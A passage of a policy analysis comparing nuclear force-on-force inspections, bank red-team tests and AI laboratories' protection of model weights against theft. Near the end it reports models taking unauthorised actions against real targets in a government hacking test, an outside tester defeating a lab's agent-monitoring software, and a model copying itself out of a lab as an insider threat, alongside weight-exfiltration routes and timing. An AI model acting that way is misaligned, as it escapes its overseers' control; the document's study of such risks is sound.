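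The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest is a bigger obstacle. It applies "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate", which gives the commissioners a lot of freedom to decide how much mitigation is enough. But that wording is weak grounds for having none, and in 2019 the NRC staff treated mitigation as a legal requirement when they compared possible attack teams. The handover would remove the independent attackers and the NRC's laser gear, and might end the agency's control of the scenarios, so the agency will need other ways to mitigate conflicts. It could require attackers from another company, bring in outside controllers, or choose the target itself and reveal it only to the people who prepare the exercise.

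The NRC's lawyers have not publicly defended the handover. The general counsel's office had no legal objection to the staff's February package, but that package kept the NRC-run exercises, so the clearance doesn't cover the handover, which the commissioners added. The staff said in 2016 that a similar idea from NEI would need legal analysis, and neither their 2026 paper nor the decision Safford recorded contains one.

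Lyman and the Union of Concerned Scientists believe that the conflicts of interest already make the decision illegal. That conclusion is probably premature, because the NRC hasn't yet said what protections it will require after 2028. If the transition plan leaves the attackers, the scenario and the refereeing entirely to the company being tested, their argument will be hard to rebut.

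## Have regulators run attack tests on computer networks?

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union make large banks undergo secret test attacks on their computer systems. The banks hire the attackers, and the regulators supervise. The NRC does nothing comparable. Its design basis threat includes a cyber attack, but its public descriptions of its cybersecurity inspections mention no mock attack. Its inspectors, with help from hired experts, check whether each plant's cybersecurity programme meets the agency's requirements.

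### Cybersecurity inspections at nuclear plants

In 2025 the NRC completed 26 cybersecurity inspections, which produced 41 of its 61 security findings at power plants. That is about 1.6 findings per inspection. Inspectors completed the ten other security procedures a total of 259 times and made about one finding for every 13 completions. The comparison is rough because the procedures differ in length, but cybersecurity inspections have produced more findings than any other procedure ever since they began in 2022. The NRC considered 59 of the 61 findings very minor. It gave the other two a higher severity level but did not say publicly which inspections they came from.

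Like other compliance inspections, these show which requirements a plant has not met, but not whether an attack would succeed. It is useful to find that a company left a digital controller off its list of equipment to protect, because a forgotten device is unlikely to be protected. But an intruder might still be unable to reach that controller, and a plant with no findings might have staff who would give their passwords to a caller claiming to be from the IT department.

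The number of findings is also a poor measure of progress. NRC staff consider a high number normal for a fairly new requirement and expect it to fall as companies' programmes mature. But the planned move to less frequent inspections would also lower the number, and so would the staff's proposal to use only one hired expert per inspection and perhaps none from 2029.

### Secret attacks on banks

In a *threat-led penetration test*, a group called the *red team* imitates real attackers in an authorised attack on an organisation's live computer systems. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical faults, often in a single system. A threat-led test follows an attack through the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). This makes it similar to a force-on-force inspection, which stages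 a mock assault on a nuclear plant rather than just inspecting its fence.

Britain's version, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England runs it with the country's other financial regulators. They choose which firms to test, including banks, insurers and the companies that run payment systems, and can request a test after a cyber incident. A firm can also ask for one, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

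The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a common EU method for attack tests. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but the tests are compulsory for many firms under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, the same interval as for nuclear plants, although the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. Article 27 requires testers to be of the "highest suitability and reputability", according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 27 DORA*.

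The Commission's 2025 regulation sets the detailed rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU. They normally apply to systemically important banks, the largest insurers and stock exchanges, and payment companies that have handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. An authority can excuse a firm if its size or risks don't justify a test. The ECB is the authority for the largest banks it supervises and has adopted TIBER-EU for their tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

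### One test from start to finish

An EU test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within three months, the bank must name someone to lead the test and choose a code name that doesn't reveal which bank it is. Within six months, it must propose which critical functions the testers will attack. The proposal goes to the bank's board and then to the authority for approval. The testers' objectives inside the bank's systems are called *flags*. For a bank that handles payments in several countries, a flag could be the ability to approve a payment.

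Inside the bank, only the board and a small *control team* know about the test. The staff who defend the network, called the *blue team*, aren't told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual and distort the result.

An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. For this bank, it might describe a criminal gang that breaks in through suppliers, a database administrator with a grudge, and a foreign intelligence service. The company proposes attack scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks at least three, one of which may be based on a threat that hasn't appeared yet. The authority must approve the intelligence report and then the testers' plan.

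For at least 12 weeks, the testers attack the systems the bank uses every day. They might send an employee a false invoice, take over her laptop and find an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet. The testers report to the control team and the authority at least once a week.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as a working account on the internal network. This lets them test the inner defences even if the outer ones hold, which a force-on-force exercise doesn't do. If the blue team detects the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret. It also has to keep the blue team from overreacting, for example by shutting down the payment system.

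The control team tells the blue team about the test only after the attack has ended. The testers write their report within four weeks. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team writes its own report and replays the attack with the testers. The replay might show that the stolen password set off an alarm but an analyst dismissed it. The two sides then explore weaknesses together, including some the testers had no chance to try.

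Once the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the cause, the remedy, the people responsible and the expected completion date. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. It can withhold it if, for example, someone broke the test's confidentiality. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure, and a bank whose testers captured every flag can still receive one.

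An EU bank that used all the time allowed would take about 14 months to complete a test, excluding waits for approvals. Britain's CBEST tests take 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. The two kinds of test follow much the same steps, but British regulators choose which of a firm's services to test, while an EU bank proposes them itself.

CBEST also lets the firm immediately repair weaknesses that the intelligence company finds before the attack begins. The testers can then simulate those weaknesses, so they can still try the rest of the attack without the firm having to stay exposed.

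### How the bank tests differ from force-on-force exercises

The table compares the two kinds of bank test with the NRC's inspections as they worked in 2025.

| | NRC force-on-force | CBEST | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the attacker? | The commissioners set the limits and NRC inspectors write the scenarios | An intelligence company hired by the firm, with comments from the regulator | An intelligence company proposes scenarios, the bank picks and the authority approves |
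| Who supplies and pays the testers? | The nuclear industry | The firm hires an accredited company | The bank hires a company or, in some cases, uses its own staff |
| Do the defenders get a warning? | Yes | No | No |
| How long does the attack last? | Two short exercises in one week | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| What happens after a defeat? | Repairs and a low-severity finding | Repairs that the regulator supervises | Repairs under a plan that goes to the authority |

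The biggest advantage of the bank tests is surprise. Testers are unlikely to be shot, so they can attack for months while the staff work as usual. The tests can therefore reveal everyday lapses like those that exercises missed at Peach Bottom and Y-12.

Unlike the NRC, bank regulators also include foreign states among the attackers. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* lists highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders as the attackers that CBEST testers imitated most often in 2025.

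Testers can't fully imitate a real intelligence service, which may prepare for months and can break laws that testers have to obey. The Bank of England partly compensates by asking the testers afterwards what else they could have achieved with more time and resources, and leg-ups also help. However, a CBEST test may have to leave out physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a network with traffic, so it might not reveal that a thief could walk into the server room.

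Choosing attackers separately for each bank keeps the tests up to date but makes the results hard to compare. Testers may imitate a foreign intelligence service at one bank and a criminal gang at another. The design basis threat sets the same upper limit on the simulated attackers for every nuclear plant. The EU method lets the bank's own employee choose among the proposed scenarios, so the authority has to check that the bank isn't avoiding the ones it fears most.

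A firm that does badly in one of these tests faces few direct consequences. The Bank of England says that CBEST is "not a pass/fail test", though regulators then monitor the firm's repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer. The European Commission encourages authorities to use test managers who aren't supervising the same bank during the test, partly to help the bank learn from it. British test teams include the regulators' supervisory staff, which makes it easier to follow up on weaknesses but may also make a firm more anxious to look good.

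### Who may play the attackers?

Bank testers have their own conflict of interest, because the bank they attack is their customer. A testing company that embarrasses the bank might not be hired again.

According to the Bank of England, a firm might cheat by leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning its security staff, altering the final reports or pressing the testers for a good result. Testers must report any suspicion of this to the regulator. If the testers manipulate a test, the firm must report them to CREST, the professional body that helps to accredit them. These duties do little to stop cheating if both sides want a good result, so it is important that the regulator also sees the plans and gets regular updates during the attack.

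In 2025 the Bank of England also urged firms to hire a different testing company each time and said regulators would ask about cases where they hadn't. It said this would bring in new methods and keep firms from depending on one company. Rotation should also make testers more independent, because those who don't expect to return have less reason to please the firm they're testing.

In the EU, the threat intelligence must always come from outside the bank and its corporate group. The analysts who provide it can't help defend the bank at the same time, and if they work for the same company as the testers, the two teams must be separate. A team of external testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years' experience each. The testers' company must also supply at least five references from earlier tests.

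Some firms may use their own employees as testers, but only if the authority approves. The rules for these internal teams include the following:

- The team has a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's IT company for the past 12 months.
- The bank has a written policy for assessing their skills and conflicts of interest.
- Their work on the test must not weaken the bank's real defences.
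- The bank must hire external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal.

With one test every three years, nine years could pass between external tests. Article 26 therefore requires the large banks that the ECB supervises directly to use external testers every time. The NRC has so far announced no comparable limit for plants that supply their own attackers after 2028.

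### What did the testers find?

Testers used 469 successful tactics in the 13 CBEST assessments covered by the Bank of England's 2025 summary, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic can be a small step, such as collecting employees' names and email addresses from public websites. The Bank doesn't say how many tactics failed or how often the testers captured their flags, so the number doesn't show how many firms a real attacker could have seriously harmed.

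The descriptions of the weaknesses are more useful. Testers exploited unpatched computers, weak passwords and accounts with more access than their users needed. Employees had saved passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling, which would help an attacker who had stolen an employee's login details. Some firms hadn't properly separated their software development systems from the systems that run the business, and some were poor at detecting attackers copying data out of the network.

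The same firms scored themselves above their targets in every area of threat intelligence, the gathering and use of information about attackers. The scores and the test attacks measure different things, so both results can be right. A firm can do well on an assessment of its processes and still keep passwords in a spreadsheet where an intruder can read them.

These basic faults have persisted. British regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. This could mean the tests don't lead to lasting improvements, and the Bank warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying problem in place. But regulators don't test the same firms every year, and a skilled tester will probably always find someone with a weak password in a company with thousands of employees.

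The regulators could help settle the question by publishing how firms did in successive tests, especially how long the testers went unnoticed. They could do this without naming the firms. The NRC currently publishes how often the mock attackers win, without describing their methods. The Bank of England describes how testers get in but doesn't publish their success rate.

### Costs and dangers

The minimum staffing for an EU test is three testers for 12 weeks and two intelligence analysts for four weeks, which comes to 44 person-weeks if they all work full time. Planning, reports and the time of the bank's own staff add to the cost. Companies in the same group that share computer systems can save money by holding a joint test, which is the preferred option under EU rules if it is just as effective.

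Qualified testers may also be hard to find. In exceptional cases, the European Commission lets a bank hire testers who don't meet every requirement, if the bank deals with the extra risks and records how. The Bank of England warns that how long a test takes depends partly on when accredited companies are available. Both regulators evidently expect shortages, though neither statement shows how severe they are.

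Testers who attack live systems can crash them or damage, lose or reveal customers' data. Defenders who believe the attack is real can also cause harm by disconnecting something important. Under the EU rules, external testers need insurance, and all testers must be able to shut down their tools, remove any malicious software afterwards and securely delete stolen passwords. The control team can suspend the attack at any time if it threatens serious harm. These precautions reduce the risk, but a bank can eliminate it only by testing a copy of its systems, which would make the attack less realistic.

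There is little public evidence that the tests make banks safer. Before 2023, regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The published summaries describe weaknesses but don't compare later thefts or disruptions at tested and untested firms. Such a comparison would be difficult because regulators concentrate on the largest firms, which probably also attract the most capable attackers. The EU's detailed rules took effect only in July 2025, so few banks have probably completed a test under them.

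## What attacker must AI laboratories withstand, and who checks?

No US authority has told AI laboratories which attackers they must protect their model weights against. The nearest equivalent to a design basis threat is a scale that RAND proposed in 2024, which pairs five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with five levels of security. Laboratories have borrowed from the scale, but they choose which attackers to plan for and do most of the checking of their defenses themselves.

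### RAND's five attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and used the experts' judgement to score how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribing staff or getting a spy hired. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, so it overlaps a little with the NRC's mock attacks.

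RAND uses the scores to assign each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals can skip the defences against these eight methods, but a foreign intelligence agency could then use any of them.

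The table lists the tests that RAND adds at each of its security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at any level should also have everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom the system should stop | Tests of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Reviews by outsiders and basic red-teaming |
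| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | A well-funded outside red team that sees the designs and code, and also tests insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Attempts to copy out the weights, both by hand and with automated tools |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for software flaws that nobody has reported |

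RAND includes attack tests in its security measures from SL2 upwards. At SL4, it also calls for people with experience of intelligence agencies. But it leaves the laboratories to carry out these measures themselves, and gives no regulator the job of choosing the red team or seeing its results.

The definitions promise only that a system will *probably* stop its attackers. That matters more for computer networks than for nuclear plants, because hackers who fail can usually try again. Suppose a laboratory stops 95 per cent of the operations that a certain class of attacker launches against it, and faces 20 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

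1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

RAND puts the most capable states in the SL4 class partly because they can run operations at that level more than 100 times a year, though against many targets. A regulator adopting RAND's scale would have to decide how many attempts a laboratory should withstand, as well as how strong an attacker to assume.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some considered it unsafe for more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. An authority that made SL4 or SL5 compulsory would be taking sides in these disputes.

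### A scale without a requirement

The design basis threat specifies which attackers a nuclear licensee must defeat. RAND's scale describes roughly what a company would need to stop each class of attacker, but not which class it must stop. RAND calls its levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and no US authority has made them binding.

RAND could publish its whole scale because the scale doesn't reveal how well any particular laboratory is defended. The NRC has to keep its detailed threat secret because every plant prepares for the same one, so publishing it would reveal what they are all defended against. The public still can't use RAND's scale to compare laboratories, because nobody publicly states which level each has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's personal estimate of the level that laboratories had reached.

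The NRC leaves defense against an "enemy of the United States" to the government, while RAND devotes its top two levels to state attackers. RAND's choice makes sense for weights, because an intelligence agency is much less likely to start a war by breaking into a company's network than by attacking a reactor. But RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

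A regulator that demanded SL5 would be requiring something no company could do in 2024, while stopping at SL3 would be more realistic but would leave out some of the likeliest and most capable thieves. The NRC's exclusion at least makes somebody else responsible, however vaguely, for the attackers that a plant doesn't have to stop. No comparable rule makes a US agency responsible for protecting a laboratory's weights from attackers the laboratory can't stop.

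Weaker attackers still deserve attention. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by early 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Preparing for the strongest states

Since March 2025, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has been working out how a laboratory could reach the top level. Its members include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's preliminary draft, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion. This description is more specific than anything in the public version of the design basis threat.

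Under the draft, laboratories keep the weights in *weight enclaves*, small sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only code that the laboratory has tested and approved may run there. The hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who gets past every other defence still can't copy the weights quickly.

RAND estimated that leading models already took up terabytes of storage in 2024. If a model's weights occupy two terabytes and an enclave limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days. That delay helps defenders only if they are monitoring the traffic, just as a wall at a nuclear plant helps guards only if they know that somebody is climbing it.

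Such a limit would also disrupt ordinary work. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several distant sites infeasible. Some of RAND's experts had already considered similar limits and thought them extremely useful for preventing theft, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate use.

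Makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to withstand physical attack, according to the draft, and improved chips take years to develop. Private companies may also need government help to vet their employees thoroughly enough. The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on slow tasks such as constructing secure buildings.

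The draft adapts US government rules for buildings that hold highly classified information, but surprisingly lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a building meets them. The company would therefore judge its own readiness for an attack by a thousand expert spies. The task force calls the draft a starting point, so this may change.

The draft's acknowledgements list the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, among others. They include a note that being thanked doesn't imply agreement with everything in the draft, so neither company has promised to follow it. Under a proposal published by IFP, a US think tank, the White House would coordinate the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to make SL5 possible within two to three years.

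Even if a laboratory protected its weights perfectly, a rival who learned how it trains its models might be able to build something similar. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes of attacker to the theft of such knowledge and finds 44 methods. This theft is harder to prevent than the theft of weights, because somebody can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would stop.

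### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). RAND's similarly named SL3 covers a different set of attackers, including insiders such as disgruntled employees. Anthropic aims ASL-3 at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's latest risk assessment on the security blog rud.is. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop those attackers.

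Until May 2025, Anthropic's exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then widened the exclusion to cover both sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026). The company called this a minor revision and made it in the same month that it began applying ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

How much the change leaves out depends on who counts as sophisticated. A broad reading could cover many of the engineers who work on the systems that hold the weights, and perhaps staff at the cloud companies that run those systems. Anthropic may have been correcting a promise it couldn't keep, which is better than leaving it uncorrected. But the company was able to redefine the attacker on its own, just before the standard was due to apply. When the NRC's commissioners weakened the 2003 draft of the design basis threat,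 they at least had to vote on it, and government auditors later examined their reasons.

The August report lists ten controls, including a limit on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and software that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, then removed the caveats from the public version without showing which controls they concerned. Readers therefore can't tell which controls have gaps.

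Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computers at companies whose security varies, and its models' growing abilities help attackers faster than they help defenders. As Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse in other ways, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a higher standard for the industry than for the company itself. It says that security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 would probably be necessary once a model can do either of two things:

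- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons
- automate the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically

Anthropic recommends this for all leading developers. Its own plan for models that could help create new weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for automated research it plans ambitious projects to improve security. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions of the policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

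Anthropic argues that it can't make the world safe alone, because less careful developers would overtake it if it stopped. For security, that argument is reasonable when several laboratories have similar models. A thief who finds one laboratory well defended can steal from another, so the first laboratory's extra spending achieves little. The argument fails when one laboratory has a model that nobody else can match, because the thief can't steal an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

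### Who checks Anthropic's defences?

In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to hire outside red teams and penetration testers to imitate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned to use fake model weights to reveal any intruder who accessed them. The plans are sensible and close to what RAND recommends for SL3, but Anthropic called them non-binding. Its policy doesn't require it to publish how far the testers got.

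Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside check. In the first, experts review the company's risk reports, including nearly everything it withholds from the public. This review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, asks for it, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In the second, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but doesn't judge the results.

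The rules on who may review a risk report are stricter than those that governed Wackenhut's mock attackers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But the reviewers mostly read what the company has written and ask questions about it. The policy requires them to know about tests for dangerous AI behaviour, but doesn't mention experience of breaking into networks.

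In February and March 2026, Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks trying to defeat the internal software that monitors its AI agents. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise tested defenses against misbehaving AI systems, so it provides little evidence about whether a thief could copy the model weights. It does show that a laboratory can let an outsider attack a sensitive system and publish part of the result.

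In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released generally. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors did not need an unknown software flaw in Anthropic's main systems or the resources of a state.

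### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its plans more directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations whose benefit depends on other developers adopting them too.

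The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead links security to its own "High" and "Critical" capability grades. It describes the High standard mainly through a list of controls, and includes regular third-party audits. An auditor can establish whether the controls exist and work as described, but neither that finding nor the capability grade shows whether they would stop a particular class of attacker.

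The three companies therefore use three different scales for much the same problem. A customer or regulator who wanted to know which companies could stop a criminal gang would have to translate between the scales and then trust each company's account of its own progress.

### What do the laws require?

The European Union comes closest to requiring test attacks. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber attacks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it set their own security goal by naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders as well as outsiders without state backing.

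The code's security measures include red-teaming, in which testers attack the defences. But companies can organise the attacks themselves, or use other measures that achieve the same aim. Large European banks have less freedom, because an authority must approve their attack plans and follow the tests as they happen.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, impose fines and evaluate a model, and for an evaluation it can ask for access to the model or its source code. This access would help the Commission study what the model does, but it doesn't authorize the Commission to stage a break-in at the company that owns the model.

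California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that these defences must withstand, or require anyone to test them with attacks, so a company could in principle comply by accurately describing weak security.

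The NRC had a similar problem in the 1990s, when a plant that followed its approved security plan complied with the rules even if mock attackers had beaten its guards. California's law is even weaker, because the state doesn't approve AI companies' plans. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies largely on frameworks the companies write.

The European and Californian requirements overlap enough for one document to address much of both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a fill-in template for developers that draws on the EU code and SB 53, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with them. A template saves work and makes companies' promises easier to compare, but it can't show whether the companies have kept those promises.

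Voluntary agreements add more observers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These observers could learn a lot about how a laboratory guards its weights, particularly if they can talk freely to its security staff. But neither the accord nor the pledges are known to require a company to let anyone try to steal the weights.

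### Has a government ever tried to steal the weights?

No government body is publicly known to have staged an attack on an AI laboratory to test how well it protects its model weights. One may have done so in secret, since neither the government body nor the laboratory would have much reason to announce the test.

Governments do test the models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has announced a task force from several agencies to examine leading models for national security risks before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Britain's AI Security Institute already runs such tests. In July 2026 it deliberately gave several models access to the internet and ran one hacking challenge 122 times with them. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

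Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The test therefore showed what the model might do if someone removed them, as a thief with the weights could. This makes the theft of such a model more worrying, but the test did not measure how hard the theft would be.

The results also make the AI model itself a possible attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures designed specifically against it. Such a model would already be inside the network and might be using the same systems as the engineers who are supposed to contain it.

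## How could a regulator test the protection of model weights?

A regulator could have skilled attackers try to copy a harmless file that a laboratory guards as closely as its real weights. Several authors have proposed that governments test AI laboratories by attacking them. They mostly discuss who should attack and how often, and say less about matters that caused trouble in the nuclear programme, such as what counts as a defeat.

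### Proposals for government attacks

The most aggressive plan comes from Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the essay behind the IFP proposal mentioned earlier. Nevo wants "live-fire" exercises every three months against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them. They would exploit unreported software flaws, break into buildings and trick employees, and would start some tests with an insider's login details. Companies would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

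*AI Security Priorities*, which lists Nevo as a senior author, also recommends government-led attacks, because a government can base them on intelligence about real attackers. It says no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. The paper mainly lists what a future standard for such tests should contain, including the team's size, budget and permitted tactics. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells these tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. Government-led attacks might take work away from Irregular, although governments are also among its customers.

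In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry more about attackers secretly tampering with a model than about theft. Few people can both break into a network as an intelligence agency would and corrupt a model's training, so the paper proposes dividing the testing. Intelligence agencies would attack the company's infrastructure, and specialised security firms would attack copies of its training systems. The paper's precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US infrastructure and military networks. The exercise exposed poor defences and led to the creation of what became Cyber Command. The US government could order changes to its own military networks, but it would need some legal or commercial leverage to require them of a private laboratory.

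IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would include attack tests at leading laboratories, again to find tampering.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), compares seven US security regimes, including the nuclear one, and outlines four approaches for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute inside the Commerce Department to inspect high-risk developers and run its own penetration tests. The institute could also impose penalties and suspend a company's operations. The other three are security approval for companies that sell to the government, certification by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest approach to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They don't choose among the four because they think the choice should depend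 mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become.

The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like the government tests described earlier, the framework covers the models and not the laboratories' defences.

These proposals leave much of a test's design unspecified. Except where a source is named, the design below is an inference from the nuclear and bank programmes.

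### Authority and the attacker

A regulator would need a law that requires laboratories to stop a specified kind of attacker, not just to follow their own security plans. The law would also have to authorise the test attacks, because breaking into computers is normally a crime. A laboratory's consent isn't enough if a cloud company owns the servers.

Voluntary tests could start sooner. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting with one or two companies and adding two or three in the second year. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. The pilot would let the regulator make its early mistakes before penalties depended on the results. The volunteers would probably be better defended than average, so their results would be weak evidence of how secure other companies are.

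The regulator would also have to set the same attacker strength for every laboratory. RAND's attacker classes are a reasonable start. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker at the SL3 level as about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and one at SL4 as about 100 people working for roughly a year with up to $10 million.

The SL4 attacker would use about 100 person-years of work, and no regulator could afford to match that at every laboratory. The minimum team for an EU bank test uses less than one person-year. The regulator can make up part of the difference by giving the testers what a real attacker would have spent months obtaining, such as an employee's account and a description of the network. The results would be easier to compare if every team got the same help.

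Banerjee and Aarne suggest that tests of tampering give the attackers every advantage in the first round and remove some in each later round. A regulator could test for theft the same way. If a laboratory failed to stop testers who started with an administrator's account but stopped those who started with an ordinary employee's, the regulator would learn more than from a single win or loss.

### What has to go wrong for the weights to leave?

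For model weights, the equivalent of a nuclear plant's target set is the smallest combination of conditions that lets a usable copy get out. Normally, someone must be able to read the files, there must be a way to get the copy out, and the defenders must fail to interrupt the copying in time. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) similarly recommends that designers of AI data centres decide which losses to prevent before they study particular threats.

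Suppose a laboratory keeps its weights at two sites. At the first, two people must approve any access, and an alarm monitors the only link to the outside. At the second, which serves customers, one administrator can read the weights, and nobody monitors the link that technicians use for maintenance. However well the laboratory guards the first site, the testers should attack the second, because a thief there needs only one account.

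The laboratory would therefore have to list every copy of the weights and every route by which they could leave. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names three kinds of route: the main network, the separate network used to manage the machines, and hidden channels. Existing data centre standards don't help much in making this list. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that they don't yet define model weights as critical data and lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft.

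The regulator must also decide how much of the file an attacker has to take for it to count as a theft, as the NRC does for bomb material with a threshold called the formula quantity. A thief with most of a model might be able to rebuild the rest for much less than the whole model cost to train, so the threshold should be well below the full file.

### How long does the copying take?

A laboratory can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave. In this invented example, the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the laboratory caps its outgoing link at 100 megabits a second:

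16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

The staff pass the test if they notice the copying and stop it within those 44 hours. The testers start on a Friday night. An alarm goes off after 3 hours, but nobody reads it for another 14. The analyst who reads it needs 3 more hours to get permission to cut the link. The staff cut it after 20 hours in total, when less than half of the file has left.

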